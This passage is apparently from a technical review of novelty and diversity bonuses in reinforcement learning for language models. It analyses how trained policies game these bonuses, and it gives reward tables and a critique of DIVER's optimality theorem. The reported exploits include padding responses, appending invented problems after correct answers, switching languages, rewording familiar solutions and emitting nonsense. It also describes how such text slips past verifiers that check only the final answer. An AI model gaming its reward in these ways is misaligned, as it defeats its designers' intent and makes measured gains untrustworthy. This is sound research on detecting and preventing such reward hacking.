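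Training for pass@$k$ at a single value of $k$ may not be the best way to improve pass@$k$, even at that value. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MaxRL, which combines signals from many values of $k$. MaxRL beat PKPO at every $k$ tested, including at $k=16$ when PKPO was trained specifically for pass@16.

Like GRPO, these methods get no signal when every rollout is wrong, even though the formula gives the hardest problems the most weight. Pass@k training can help a policy keep and strengthen solutions it occasionally finds, but finding the first one still depends on chance or another form of exploration. Matrenok and colleagues say that no such exploration method is yet established for language models.

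## How models earn the bonus without finding new solutions

Every novelty or diversity bonus depends on a number that a formula or network computes from text. A policy can raise this number by finding a new solution, but also by writing more, changing the subject, rephrasing a familiar solution or producing nonsense. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises the measured reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted. Reward hacking can begin by accident, when one rollout rambles and scores higher as a result. GRPO then makes rambling more likely in later rollouts.

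### Longer responses

The most direct test of this problem compares four versions of DIVER, the method that rewards differences in wording and formulas. Hu, Zhang and colleagues gave the bonus to correct responses only, to wrong responses only, to all responses, or to all responses with a penalty on length. When wrong responses could receive the bonus, responses became much longer and test accuracy fell sharply. The length penalty limited the growth, but accuracy remained poor. Giving the bonus only to correct responses avoided both problems.

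Longer text can earn more because of how DIVER measures similarity. BLEU asks what share of a response's own word sequences also occur in another response. If $s$ of them do and $u$ don't, the share is

$$\frac{s}{s+u}$$

Suppose a response copies another rollout's 400-word solution exactly. Its similarity to that rollout is 1, so its diversity is 0. If it then adds 400 words that the other rollout lacks, its diversity rises to about 0.5, and with 1,200 added words it rises to about 0.75, even though the solution hasn't changed. The score for formulas works the same way. A response whose five formulas all appear elsewhere scores 0, but adding five irrelevant ones raises the score to 0.5.

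BLEU's length correction lowers similarity only when a response is shorter than the one it is compared with, so it makes shortened copies look diverse. A word-for-word copy of the first half of another solution has a similarity of $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, and therefore a diversity of 0.63. The wording score alone rewards cutting a solution in half more than doubling its length. The formula score doesn't reward this, because a shortened copy contains no new formulas, and that may be why the policies learned to write more instead of less.

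DIVER's bonus is at most 0.065, but GRPO's normalisation magnifies even a bonus this small when every answer in a group is wrong, so the damage probably started in those groups. This would also explain why the length penalty didn't restore accuracy. The penalty reduced the reward for one way of being different, but training still reinforced wrong answers for being different.

If the diversity score covered only the opening of each response, padding at the end would not raise the bonus. Hu, Zhang and colleagues computed diversity from the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens of responses that were typically 1,600 to 1,800 tokens long, although they were testing how much text the score needs, not trying to prevent padding. Performance was best when the score covered the whole response, and shorter windows also reduced the policy's entropy. A window short enough to exclude padding also leaves out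 the later steps of a solution, where two approaches may differ most.

Other scores are exposed to length in different ways:

| Score | Effect of adding text |
|---|---|
| Probability of the whole response | Every added token makes the response rarer |
| Average surprise per token | Routine text lowers the score and odd text raises it |
| Share of word sequences or formulas found in no other rollout | Any text that the other rollouts lack raises the score |
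| Embedding distance | Text on another subject usually raises the score |
| Count of the final answer | None, unless the verifier reads a different answer |
| Strategy group chosen by a language model | None, if the model follows instructions to ignore length |

A bonus for responses with low overall probability is the easiest to earn through padding. A hundred extra tokens with a probability of 0.9 each make a response about 38,000 times less likely, even though none of them is surprising.

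### Unrelated text

A model can pad a response without making it very long. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues found this when they used their determinant-based method, DQO, to train a model on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, with a verifier as the only judge of quality. In one problem, Gretchen has 70 gold coins, 30 more than she has silver coins, and the model has to find the total. The trained model correctly worked out that she has 40 silver coins and 110 coins in all. It then wrote out a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5 and began to solve that too.

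Adding a question can raise a response's diversity credit because DQO represents the whole response with one embedding. Suppose four rollouts give identical correct solutions and each receives a diversity credit of 0.22. If one of them adds an unrelated question that turns its embedding by 45 degrees, its credit rises to 0.49, while the credit of the others rises only to 0.26. The verifier gives all four a reward of 1, so GRPO reinforces the padded response more than the others. If all four add questions on different subjects, and each question turns the embedding in a different direction, each response could receive 0.56. The policy therefore gets the most credit by adding a different question every time.

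A verifier can't discourage this exploit because it checks only the final answer. A reward model scores the whole response, and Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues report that the exploit did not occur when they used one.

They also tried to repair the bonus itself by multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the prompt and response embeddings, so that straying from the subject would reduce the reward. The policy learned to stray less obviously. In one prompt, Bobby takes a 30-minute lunch and two 15-minute breaks each day, and the question is how many hours these add up to over five days. The model correctly answered 5, then invented a problem about walking Bobby's dog, which is on a diet, and calculated that seven meals require 14 minutes of walking.

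The invented problem has an odd condition about what happens when the dog eats twice, which the solution ignores. But it is about Bobby and, like the prompt, asks for an amount of time, so it keeps the similarity factor high while adding something that other rollouts are unlikely to contain. Text can score high on similarity to the prompt by staying on the same subject, even if it doesn't help answer the question.

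The Bobby response also suggests a weakness in how answers are checked. It marks 5 as its final answer and later marks 14 the same way. A verifier that read the last marked answer would reject the response, so if it earned the reward, the verifier must have read the first. A simple fix would be to compute diversity only from the text up to the first marked answer. This would remove the benefit in both examples, but the policy might then learn to put irrelevant text before the answer.

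The two transcripts show that the exploit occurs, but not how often. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a reward based only on outcomes is inherently vulnerable to hacking. Their examples support a narrower conclusion, that the problem arises when the verifier checks only part of a response but the diversity score covers all of it. The policy can then change the unchecked part freely.

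When Li and colleagues replaced Darling's classifier with a count of four-word sequences, the policy switched languages and remarked on the problem's difficulty. The same gap explains this behavior. Their score is the share of a response's four-word sequences that appear in no other rollout, and most or all of the sequences in such remarks count as unique. They multiplied the bonus by correctness, so wrong answers earned nothing, and the policy padded correct ones to collect the bonus.

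The effect on accuracy was uneven. The table shows the percentage of problems that the 4-billion-parameter model solved within 128 attempts, after ordinary GRPO and after training with the four-word score.

| Benchmark | GRPO | Four-word score |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 57.5 |
| HMMT 2025 | 26.7 | 32.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 70.4 | 67.5 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 63.2 | 60.6 |

Coverage was still better on two of the four benchmarks when the policy exploited the bonus. A gain in pass@k therefore doesn't show that a policy is earning its bonus as the designers intended, so someone has to read the responses to check.

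### New wording for familiar solutions

Rewording is harder to detect than padding because every sentence can still be relevant and correct. Scores based on the probability of a response are especially likely to reward it. Suppose a solution contains ten places where the policy gives one phrase a probability of 0.8 and an equivalent phrase 0.2. Using the less common phrase every time makes the solution $4^{10}$, or about a million, times less likely. A new method might begin with a step that has a probability of 0.01, compared with 0.5 for the usual step. If the rest of the solution is equally predictable, the new method is only 50 times less likely than the usual one. A bonus for unlikely responses would therefore be larger for the reworded solution than for the new method.

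The table shows two measures of how varied the wording is, alongside the pass@10 results (in percent) that Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues obtained on GSM8K. Both measures cover ten responses to the same problem. The first is the share of four-word sequences that are distinct, and the second is one minus the average BLEU similarity. Likelihood weighting is the unlikeliness reward that He and colleagues introduced.

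| Training | Distinct four-word sequences | Difference by BLEU | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.32 | 0.09 | 87.9 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.38 | 0.12 | 92.6 |
| DQO | 0.42 | 0.14 | 91.2 |
| Likelihood weighting | 0.86 | 0.53 | 80.4 |

If the responses trained by likelihood weighting had contained as many new methods as their wording suggests, pass@10 should have risen instead of falling.

These runs aren't a fair test of the unlikeliness reward as designed. Its creators used it to choose among proofs that a program had fully checked, whereas these runs used a reward model, which also gives wrong answers some credit. The policy may have become less accurate for reasons other than rewording. The result does show that wording can become much more varied while coverage falls.

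DQO can push wording just as far if its diversity term is strong enough. The method adds an identity matrix to the table of similarities so that near-duplicates don't produce extreme penalties. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues varied the weight $\gamma$ on this matrix. For two responses with similarity $s$, the diversity term is

$$\log\left((1+\gamma)^2 - s^2\right)$$

With $\gamma = 1$, a pair with a similarity of 0.1 scores 0.22 more than one with a similarity of 0.9. The gap grows to 0.44 with $\gamma = 0.5$ and to 1.10 with $\gamma = 0.1$. Weakening the regularisation from $\gamma = 1$ to $\gamma = 0.1$ therefore makes the reward for differences about five times as strong in this example, although the weight on the diversity term hasn't changed.

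The table shows the effects. "Distinct" is the share of four-word sequences that are distinct. Quality on Dolly is the reward model's score for one response and for the best of ten. Accuracy on GSM8K is pass@1 and pass@10, in percent.

| $\gamma$ | Dolly, distinct | Dolly, quality | GSM8K, distinct | GSM8K, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 6.56 / 8.74 | 0.42 | 76.3 / 91.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 6.72 / 8.90 | 0.49 | 77.5 / 92.0 |
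| 0.1 | 0.96 | 3.44 / 6.38 | 0.79 | 73.3 / 93.9 |

Lowering $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.5 improved both variety and quality, so more variety doesn't always reduce quality. At 0.1, quality on Dolly collapsed, and even the best of ten responses scored well below the 8.39 that PPO reached without a diversity reward. Almost every four-word sequence was distinct, which would be unusual for ten sensible answers to the same request. Halving the weight on the diversity term prevented the collapse, with scores of 6.04 and 8.75 at the same $\gamma$. The strength of the bonus relative to the quality reward evidently matters more than the identity matrix alone.

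These runs used a reward model that scores the whole response. Scoring the whole response had stopped the model from adding exam questions, but it doesn't protect quality when the bonus outweighs the reward model's score.

In mathematics, by contrast, single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K fell by three points with $\gamma = 0.1$, but pass@10 rose to 93.9%, the highest figure in any of these comparisons. This looks more like a trade-off between reliability and coverage than an exploit. Doubling the weight on the diversity term as well lowered single-attempt accuracy to 63.5% and pass@10 to 91.3%.

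That last model and the one trained by likelihood weighting had almost the same share of distinct four-word sequences (0.88 and 0.86), but their pass@10 differed by 11 points. The variety of a model's wording is therefore a poor indicator of how many problems it can solve.

### Whether the scores recognise a new method

A better score would depend on a solution's method, not its wording. Researchers have proposed embeddings, formulas, trained classifiers and language-model judges for this, but have tested most of them against other automatic scores or small samples of human judgement.

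Embeddings place texts with similar content close together, so they should be less sensitive to synonyms than a count of word sequences. But all solutions to a problem have much the same content, and the differences include tone, layout and any extra material. Bobby's dog, for example, changes the content of a solution but not its method. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues repeated their experiments with other embedding models and found similar results, with a pass@10 on GSM8K between 90.4% and 91.2%. The result doesn't depend on one particular embedding model, but the models could all miss the same differences.

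The embedding distance between a model's answers can also be large because the model is bad at the task. *Forty Shades of Blue* tested models on PreScience, which asks for a follow-up to earlier research. Before any diversity training, the average distance between answers was 0.51 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.16 for Qwen3-8B, but Llama scored much lower on quality (2.62, compared with 4.25 for Qwen). The larger distance is therefore not good evidence that Llama had a wider range of research ideas.

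The same experiments include a second measure as a check on embedding distance. *Forty Shades of Blue* describes it as a small classifier that predicts whether either of two responses implies the other. Another language model labeled its training data, judging only the first 200 tokens of each response. The classifier therefore isn't based on human judgment either, but it differs from the distance that MoDA rewards. The table shows how both measures changed when MoDA trained Llama, and how they changed for GLM-4-9B on NoveltyBench.

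| Model and test | Embedding distance | Difference by implication |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, average of four tests | 0.31 to 0.39 | 0.464 to 0.464 |
| Llama, HypoBench | 0.21 to 0.32 | 0.469 to 0.410 |
| GLM, NoveltyBench | 0.41 to 0.52 | 0.544 to 0.502 |

In these cases, training increased the kind of variety it rewarded while the other measure stayed level or fell. With Qwen3-8B, both measures rose on average, embedding distance from 0.16 to 0.42 and the other only from 0.43 to 0.48. A designer who looked only at embedding distance would have overestimated the gain.

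Formulas seem closer to the method of a solution than words are, but DIVER doesn't always find them. When Hu, Zhang and colleagues checked five responses, it missed three of 17 formulas in one, five of 18 in another, and none in the other three. Whether a formula counts may therefore depend on how the policy formats it. The check also compared only the number of formulas, so it can't show whether different formulas mean different methods.

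In one of the DIVER paper's own examples, two solutions differ only in how they justify a count. The problem asks for the smallest $k$ for which there are at least 2,009 lists of $k$ real numbers where the square of each number equals the product of them all. Both solutions conclude that each number must be 1 or −1, with an even number of −1s, then count $2^{k-1}$ such lists and correctly answer 12. One uses the fact that changing a single sign switches between an even and an odd number of −1s, so half of all lists of 1s and −1s qualify, while the other adds up binomial coefficients.

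Hu, Zhang and colleagues present the two solutions as diverse reasoning, and the counting arguments do differ. But a mathematician would probably say that the solutions share their main idea. The formula score doesn't distinguish a new method from a new detail, because the binomial sums count as new formulas in either case.

Trained classifiers have the strongest validation so far, but Darling's classifier differed from human labels on 22% of open-ended test pairs and from a language model's labels on 11% of mathematics pairs. A group of eight rollouts contains 28 pairs, so at these rates about six classifications per group would be wrong for open-ended prompts and about three for mathematics. Each error changes the diversity scores of both rollouts in the pair by 1/7.

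The classifier's errors would mostly add noise if they were random, but training is likely to make them less random, because the policy learns to produce responses that the classifier mistakenly labels as different. An error rate measured on ordinary responses may therefore understate the error rate at the end of training. Having annotators also label pairs of responses from the trained policy would help.

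Some indirect evidence suggests that the mathematics classifier recognises more than wording. It worked better as a reward than four-word sequences did. It also found more strategies in Punjwani and Goldblum's student models over successive rounds, even as the models' wording became less varied. If the classifier had responded mainly to wording, the number of strategies it found should have fallen too.

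Language-model judges can follow an explicit definition of a new method, but without one they may count different wording as diversity. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to judge which model's answers were more diverse without defining diversity. On GSM8K, it gave GRPO 0.2 and DQO 0.5. It marked GRPO down for repeated statements about breaking the problem down and credited DQO for phrases such as "Let's denote the total number". It also mentioned varied strategies, but the examples it quoted showed only differences in phrasing.

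Its other assessments were similar. For everyday instructions, it counted formatting and humour as strengths. For short stories, it counted the characters' different names and professions in DQO's favour, although it also reported that many of the stories were about retired people reflecting on the past.

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues checked the judge against people on 18 prompts. For each prompt, the judge and the human participants scored from 0 to 1 how strongly they considered DQO's four answers more diverse than the baseline's. Both favoured DQO on 16 prompts. The team describes the two sets of scores as highly correlated, but the published scores have a correlation of only about 0.41. On one prompt the judge gave DQO 0.80 while people gave it 0.51, which is almost a tie. The judge seems good enough to identify which of these two models is more varied overall, but much less reliable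 on a particular group of answers, which is what a reward has to score.

Only about five of these prompts came from mathematics, and participants rated diversity in general rather than differences in method. A more useful test would collect solutions that a mathematician had sorted by method, including reworded copies of the same solution, and measure how often each score grouped them correctly.

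### Incoherent text

Nonsense is an extreme case of both rewording and unrelated text. It shares few word sequences with other text, and a policy that usually writes sensibly assigns it very low probability, so its surprise is high. Suppose a response has 300 tokens with an average surprise of 0.10. Replacing ten of them with tokens that each have a probability of one in a million raises the average to about 0.56, a change that a good new idea would rarely produce.

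A policy seldom samples unsuitable tokens, but occasional samples are enough to earn the bonus. If these tokens together have a probability of 0.1% at each step, a 1,000-token response has a 63% chance of including at least one. One strange token also makes the next ones harder to predict, so the surprise can continue for several sentences.

The surprise bonus for a particular phrase fades as the policy becomes more likely to produce it, but random text keeps earning a high bonus. When a policy scores its own samples, the expected surprise equals its entropy, which is highest when every token is equally likely. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the average surprise would then be 11.9 nats per token. Without a cap or a reward for quality, a surprise bonus would therefore push the policy toward random text.

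Bonuses based on distance can also reward nonsense, because strings of nonsense can differ more from each other than sensible answers to the same question, which have to overlap in content.

Researchers often mention this danger, but they have usually measured a loss of quality rather than incoherence itself. The table separates what they measured from what they inferred or claimed.

| Case | Measured result | Role of incoherent text |
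|---|---|---|
| DQO with $\gamma = 0.1$ on Dolly | Best-of-ten quality fell from 8.74 to 6.38 as wording became more varied | Plausible, but answers could also have been off the subject |
| MoDA's diversity-only version | Accuracy with roles was 10.7%, with a distance of 0.99 between answers | Plausible, for the same reason |
| Darling, trained on MoDA's prompts and tested on PreScience | Quality was 2.33, against 4.25 for the starting model, and distance was 0.54, against 0.16 | Unclear, since quality means resemblance to a published paper |
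| Elliptical bonus on high-temperature samples | The bonus no longer selected useful responses | Suggested as the likely cause |
| Actor bonus with a constant weight | Average accuracy was no better than with GRPO | Dai and colleagues warn of low-quality text but didn't measure it |
| MoDA without its language penalty | None given with the claim | Asserted that mixing languages lowers quality in some cases |

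The Darling result comes from *Forty Shades of Blue*, which used the method to train models on two sets of prompts, Darling's original set and MoDA's. With the original prompts, quality on PreScience was 4.03 and distance was 0.19, both close to the starting model's scores. The method was the same, so whether a bonus leads to bad text depends partly on the training prompts. The version trained on MoDA's prompts also fell from 84.5% to 63.5% on GSM8K, which is harder to attribute to an unusual measure of quality.

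Evaluators could measure incoherence directly, and fairly easily, by having people mark whether each response makes sense or by computing its probability under a language model not used in training. Without such a measurement, a fall in quality could mean that responses are nonsensical, in a different language, off topic or just worse.

The usual response is to add a rule for each exploit as it appears, as MoDA does with its penalties for length, language and formatting. *Forty Shades of Blue* says that MoDA's quality threshold prevents both verbosity and language switching, but also that the language penalty is important for maintaining quality in some cases, so the threshold evidently wasn't always enough. Even with all these rules, the version trained from GLM-4-9B added needless preambles.

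## Whether paying the bonus only for correct answers is enough

A gate limits which responses can receive a bonus, so it is more general than a rule against a single exploit such as padding or language switching. When DIVER gave its bonus only to correct answers, responses stopped growing longer and accuracy recovered. Punjwani and Goldblum found that training became unstable when every rollout could receive their RND bonus, because the model could raise its reward by writing unfamiliar nonsense.

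Both experiments compared a gate with no gate. There are several kinds of gate, though, and they treat the same responses quite differently.

### One group under three rules

Suppose four rollouts answer one problem. Two are correct, with novelty scores of 0.1 and 0.6, and two are wrong, with novelty scores of 0.1 and 0.9. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the bonus has a weight of 0.5. An ungated sum adds half the novelty score to every rollout's reward. A correct-only bonus adds it only to the two correct rollouts. A third rule multiplies correctness by novelty and needs no weight. Each cell in the table gives the reward, followed by the advantage after GRPO's normalisation.

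| Response | Novelty | No bonus | Ungated sum | Correct-only bonus | Correctness × novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, familiar | 0.1 | 1 → 1.00 | 1.05 → 0.69 | 1.05 → 0.78 | 0.10 → −0.30 |
| Correct, novel | 0.6 | 1 → 1.00 | 1.30 → 1.19 | 1.30 → 1.20 | 0.60 → 1.71 |
| Wrong, familiar | 0.1 | 0 → −1.00 | 0.05 → −1.35 | 0 → −0.99 | 0 → −0.70 |
| Wrong, novel | 0.9 | 0 → −1.00 | 0.45 → −0.53 | 0 → −0.99 | 0 → −0.70 |

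The ungated sum seems to do little harm in this group, since it halves the penalty on the novel mistake but leaves both wrong answers with negative advantages. It does more harm when a group contains no correct answer. If the policy had sampled only the two wrong rollouts, their rewards of 0.05 and 0.45 would become advantages of −1 and 1, and training would reinforce the novel mistake as strongly as it reinforces a correct answer in the "No bonus" column. Under either gate, both rewards would be zero and training would make no update.

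Multiplication can train the model to make a correct answer less likely, which the correct-only bonus avoids at this weight. The familiar correct answer gets an advantage of −0.30 because another correct answer was more novel. This happens to any correct answer whose novelty is below the group's average reward, which is 0.175 in the example. The average rises with the number of correct answers, so the effect is strongest on easy problems. If only one answer is correct and it has any novelty, its reward is above the average.

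Li and colleagues use multiplication in Darling but don't divide by the standard deviation. The advantages in the last column would then be −0.075, 0.425, −0.175 and −0.175, so the familiar correct answer still loses probability. Darling can also fail to reward a rare correct answer, because its diversity score compares a response with every other rollout in the group, including the wrong ones. If one of eight rollouts is correct and the classifier judges that all eight use the same strategy, the correct one has a diversity of zero and earns the same reward as the wrong ones. The problem then contributes nothing to training, whereas with an additive bonus the correct answer would still earn a reward of 1. Li and colleagues compared addition with multiplication only on open-ended tasks, so their results don't show how often this happens in mathematics.

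A bonus given only for correct answers doesn't help on problems the policy never solves, which were a main reason for wanting a bonus. Gao and colleagues reported gains from giving a bonus only for wrong answers, which suggests that a bonus for failures can be safe if its size is kept under control.

### Caps, schedules and thresholds

CDE, the curiosity method of Dai and colleagues, limits the bonus with a cap. The total reward for a response is

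$$\tilde r = r + \omega_t \min\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\right)$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $B$ is the average surprise per token, $\alpha$ rescales it, and $\omega_t$ is a weight that changes during training. With $\kappa = 3$, the bonus before weighting can't exceed a third of the task reward's size.

The cap's effect depends on how the verifier scores a wrong answer. If the score is 0, the cap $|r|/\kappa$ is also 0, so only correct answers can receive a bonus. If the score is −1, a wrong answer can receive as large a bonus as a correct one. The table applies both scoring rules to the same four rollouts, using the novelty scores for $\alpha B$ and a weight of 0.5.

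| Response | Wrong answers score 0 | Wrong answers score −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, familiar | 1.05 → 0.89 | 1.05 → 0.94 |
| Correct, novel | 1.17 → 1.10 | 1.17 → 1.06 |
| Wrong, familiar | 0 → −1.00 | −0.95 → −1.06 |
| Wrong, novel | 0 → −1.00 | −0.83 → −0.94 |

Dai and colleagues explain that the cap matters most when the task reward is negative, because it prevents the bonus from turning a penalty into a reward. The cap does keep the total reward negative, but GRPO subtracts the group's average before updating the policy. Suppose all four rollouts are wrong and score −1, and their novelty scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The total rewards are −0.95 three times and −0.83 once. All four are negative, but the most novel wrong answer still has an advantage of 1.73.

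CDE's critic bonus, which works with PPO, avoids this problem with a similar cap that limits the bonus to a fraction of each token's advantage instead of its reward. PPO has already subtracted the expected reward in computing the advantage, so a negative advantage stays negative after the bonus is added if the weighted cap is smaller than the advantage's magnitude.

CDE, DIVER and ExpDis all decay the bonus's weight, which limits how long the bonus influences training. In the ungated example, lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.05 changes the novel mistake's advantage from −0.53 to −0.96, almost what it would be without a bonus. But decaying the weight can't undo what the policy learned while it was high, and it has no effect in a group where the rollouts' rewards differ only in the bonus.

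Open-ended tasks have no correct answers, so a designer can require a minimum quality score instead. MoDA sets this threshold separately for each prompt. DivPO builds its preference pairs by choosing the most diverse of the high-quality responses and rejecting the least diverse response. When Li and colleagues compared DivPO with GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, DivPO gave more than twice as many distinct answers per prompt (4.34 against 2.08) but had a lower AlpacaEval win rate (43.5% against 48.7%). The two methods learn from different kinds of data, so the threshold may not explain either difference.

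When quality is multiplied by diversity, high diversity can make up for low quality. A story with a quality of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.2 scores 0.18, while a worse story with a quality of 0.5 and a diversity of 0.8 scores 0.40. The second story would get no bonus if the bonus required a quality of at least 0.6. Reward models can also give negative scores, and multiplying these by diversity penalizes bad responses more for being different. A response with a quality of −2 scores −2 if it is completely different from the others but only −0.5 if its diversity is 0.25, so the policy does better by repeating its bad responses. Shifting the quality scores so that none is negative would prevent this.

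### What a correct final answer leaves unchecked

In mathematics, a gate that limits the bonus to correct answers usually checks only the final answer. It would not have stopped DQO's policy from adding exam questions after correct answers, and it didn't stop the policy trained on the four-word score from switching languages.

A less obvious weakness of giving the bonus only to correct answers is that it relies on the verifier being right. Accepted answers are ranked only by novelty. Suppose the verifier accepts four rollouts. Three are sound solutions with a novelty of 0.1, and the fourth has a novelty of 0.9 but contains two errors that happen to cancel out. Ordinary GRPO would give all four an advantage of zero. With the correct-only bonus, the flawed solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and each sound one gets −0.58.

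Flawed solutions may well be more novel than sound ones, because sound solutions to a problem have to share some steps, while errors can take many more forms. Even a fairly reliable verifier would accept some flawed solutions. If 2% of accepted answers rest on bad reasoning, about 15% of groups with eight accepted answers contain at least one. That share of bad answers would rise as the policy learned to produce them.

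This is a prediction from the arithmetic, not an experimental result. The closest evidence is that when explorers were trained with a correct-only bonus, their reasoning usually became less faithful to their answers, but that measure also covers faults other than lucky errors. The risk should be much smaller in Lean, where a program checks every step, or in code with thorough unit tests. To test this in ordinary mathematics, people could read the most novel accepted answers from several points in training and count how many are sound.

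### When the bonus weight cancels out

Researchers often choose a small weight so that novelty can't compete with correctness. Tuyls and colleagues used 0.01, for example. In a group where every answer is correct, this precaution has no effect. If $b_i$ is the novelty of response $i$ and $\lambda$ is the weight, the reward is $1+\lambda b_i$ and the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{(1+\lambda b_i) - (1+\lambda \bar b)}{\lambda \sigma_b} = \frac{b_i - \bar b}{\sigma_b}$$

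where $\bar b$ and $\sigma_b$ are the mean and standard deviation of the novelty scores. The weight has disappeared. Four correct answers with novelty scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 have advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, whether the weight is 0.01 or 1.

A single wrong answer in the group greatly shrinks the differences in advantage between correct answers. With a bonus weight of 0.01, the correct answers with novelty scores of 0.1 and 0.3 differ in advantage by 1.79 when all four rollouts are correct, but by only 0.005 when the fourth is wrong.

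Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the size of the novelty differences. Scores of 0.100, 0.101, 0.102 and 0.103 produce the same four advantages as scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A group of nearly identical solutions therefore gets as strong an update as a group with four different methods, even if the differences in its scores are only noise. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation stops once the weighted differences are about as small as that constant.

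Decaying the weight doesn't help here for the same reason. These groups also become more common as the policy improves, so the bonus may still strongly affect a growing share of the problems even if a designer lowers the weight late in training.

This isn't necessarily harmful. Half of the correct answers in the example lose probability, but if the policy starts making mistakes on that problem, wrong answers appear in the group and correctness dominates again. Encouraging variety on solved problems may even be how small bonuses help. But the designer can't control how strong the effect is by adjusting the weight.

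DAPO skips groups whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong, so the bonus is never the only source of reward differences within a group. The bonus weight then matters again, even in groups with very few mistakes. If 15 of 16 answers are correct and the weight is 0.01, a novelty difference of 0.3 changes the advantage by only about 0.012. The drawback is that training ignores the groups where a small bonus would otherwise have had the most influence. But a program that skips groups with identical total rewards, rather than identical correctness, would keep an all-correct group because the bonuses make its rewards differ.

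Another solution is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. The advantages in the four-answer example then range from −0.0015 to 0.0015 at a weight of 0.01 and from −0.15 to 0.15 at a weight of 1, so they stay proportional to the bonus's weight.

Li and colleagues explain why dividing by the group's standard deviation can do harm. They treat each reward as a true value plus noise, so the variance within a group is roughly the variance of the true values plus that of the noise. When the true values are close together, the division mostly enlarges the noise. They found that the division made little difference in mathematics, which they attribute to the rewards of 0 and 1 having no noise. That explanation fits ordinary GRPO, but a diversity classifier makes mistakes, so multiplying correctness by its score adds noise to the reward.

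### DIVER's claim about the best policy

Hu, Zhang and colleagues present a theorem that DIVER's diversity bonus leaves the set of best policies unchanged for any constant weight. If this were true, even a bonus paid regardless of correctness couldn't make a wrong answer preferable to a right one.

The proof follows Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, who showed how to add rewards without changing which policies are best. Their method gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ earns an extra reward of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. For a response of $T$ tokens, nearly everything cancels in the total:

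$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting state $s_0$ is the prompt, which is the same for every response, so the total can affect the choice of response only through the final term.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that the original result covers tasks that continue forever or have an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. For tasks that end, Müller and Kudenko (2025) state in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the potential must be zero in every terminal state. Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to subtract its potential. The DIVER paper cites this work in support of its method.

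*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives the same condition, crediting *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017). *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) agrees, and adds that the agent's actions influence which final state it reaches, so a nonzero potential in that state can change which policy is best.

DIVER uses the diversity score $d$ as its potential. The proof subtracts $\lambda d(s)$ from the value of every state and shows that the new values fit the new rewards. This works until the last token. A finished response can't earn more reward, so its value must be 0, but the proof sets it to $-\lambda d$, and $d$ is usually above zero when a response ends.

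The four rollouts give a counterexample when their novelty scores are used as diversity scores and $\gamma = 1$. Without a gate, the novel wrong answer earns $0.9\lambda$ and the familiar correct one earns $1 + 0.1\lambda$, so the wrong answer earns more once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.25. At $\lambda = 4$, the novel wrong answer earns 3.6 and the novel correct one earns 3.4. The wrong answer then has the highest reward of the four, which contradicts the theorem.

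Setting the potential to zero at the end of each response would make the theorem apply, but the bonus would then have no effect on training. The last token's bonus would cancel the sum of the earlier ones, so every response would have a total bonus of zero, and GRPO uses only the total.

The flaw probably didn't harm DIVER's results, because the bonus was too small for a wrong answer to outscore a correct one. The gate, which the theorem doesn't cover, keeps correct answers scoring above wrong ones at any bonus weight.

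But in DIVER's ablation, accuracy fell sharply without the gate even though the bonus was small, which shows that a correct ranking isn't enough. The theorem compares only finished policies, so it doesn't rule out damage during training.

It isn't clear that a diversity bonus should leave the set of best policies unchanged. If only correctness counts, a policy that always solves problems by factoring and one that sometimes solves them by graphing are equally good, as long as both are always right. To be useful, the bonus has to score the more varied policy higher.

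### A majority vote in place of the verifier

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, prove a more modest theorem about a diversity bonus. They consider a policy that maximises expected correctness plus $\lambda$ times the average distance between two of its responses. If $D_{\max}$ is the largest possible distance and

$$0 < \lambda < \frac{1}{2D_{\max}}$$

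then every best policy gives only correct answers and uses every correct method at least some of the time. The proof assumes that solutions using different methods are further apart than solutions using the same one.

Moving a small probability $\varepsilon$ from a wrong response to a correct one raises expected correctness by $\varepsilon$. It lowers the average distance by at most about $2\varepsilon D_{\max}$, with a factor of 2 because a response can be either member of a pair. When the bonus weight is below the upper limit, the gain in correctness is always larger than the weighted loss in distance. If distances range from 0 to 1, the weight must be less than 0.5, but DIVER claims in its theorem that any constant works.

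The theorem assumes that someone knows which answers are correct. The method that Zhou and colleagues built, EVOL-RL, does without an answer key. It treats the most common final answer in each group as correct, an idea it takes from an earlier method called TTRL. Novelty then decides how much reward each response gets:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 0.5 + 0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{if the response gives the majority answer} \\ -1 + 0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{if it gives another answer} \\ -1 & \text{if it has no valid numeric answer} \end{cases}$$

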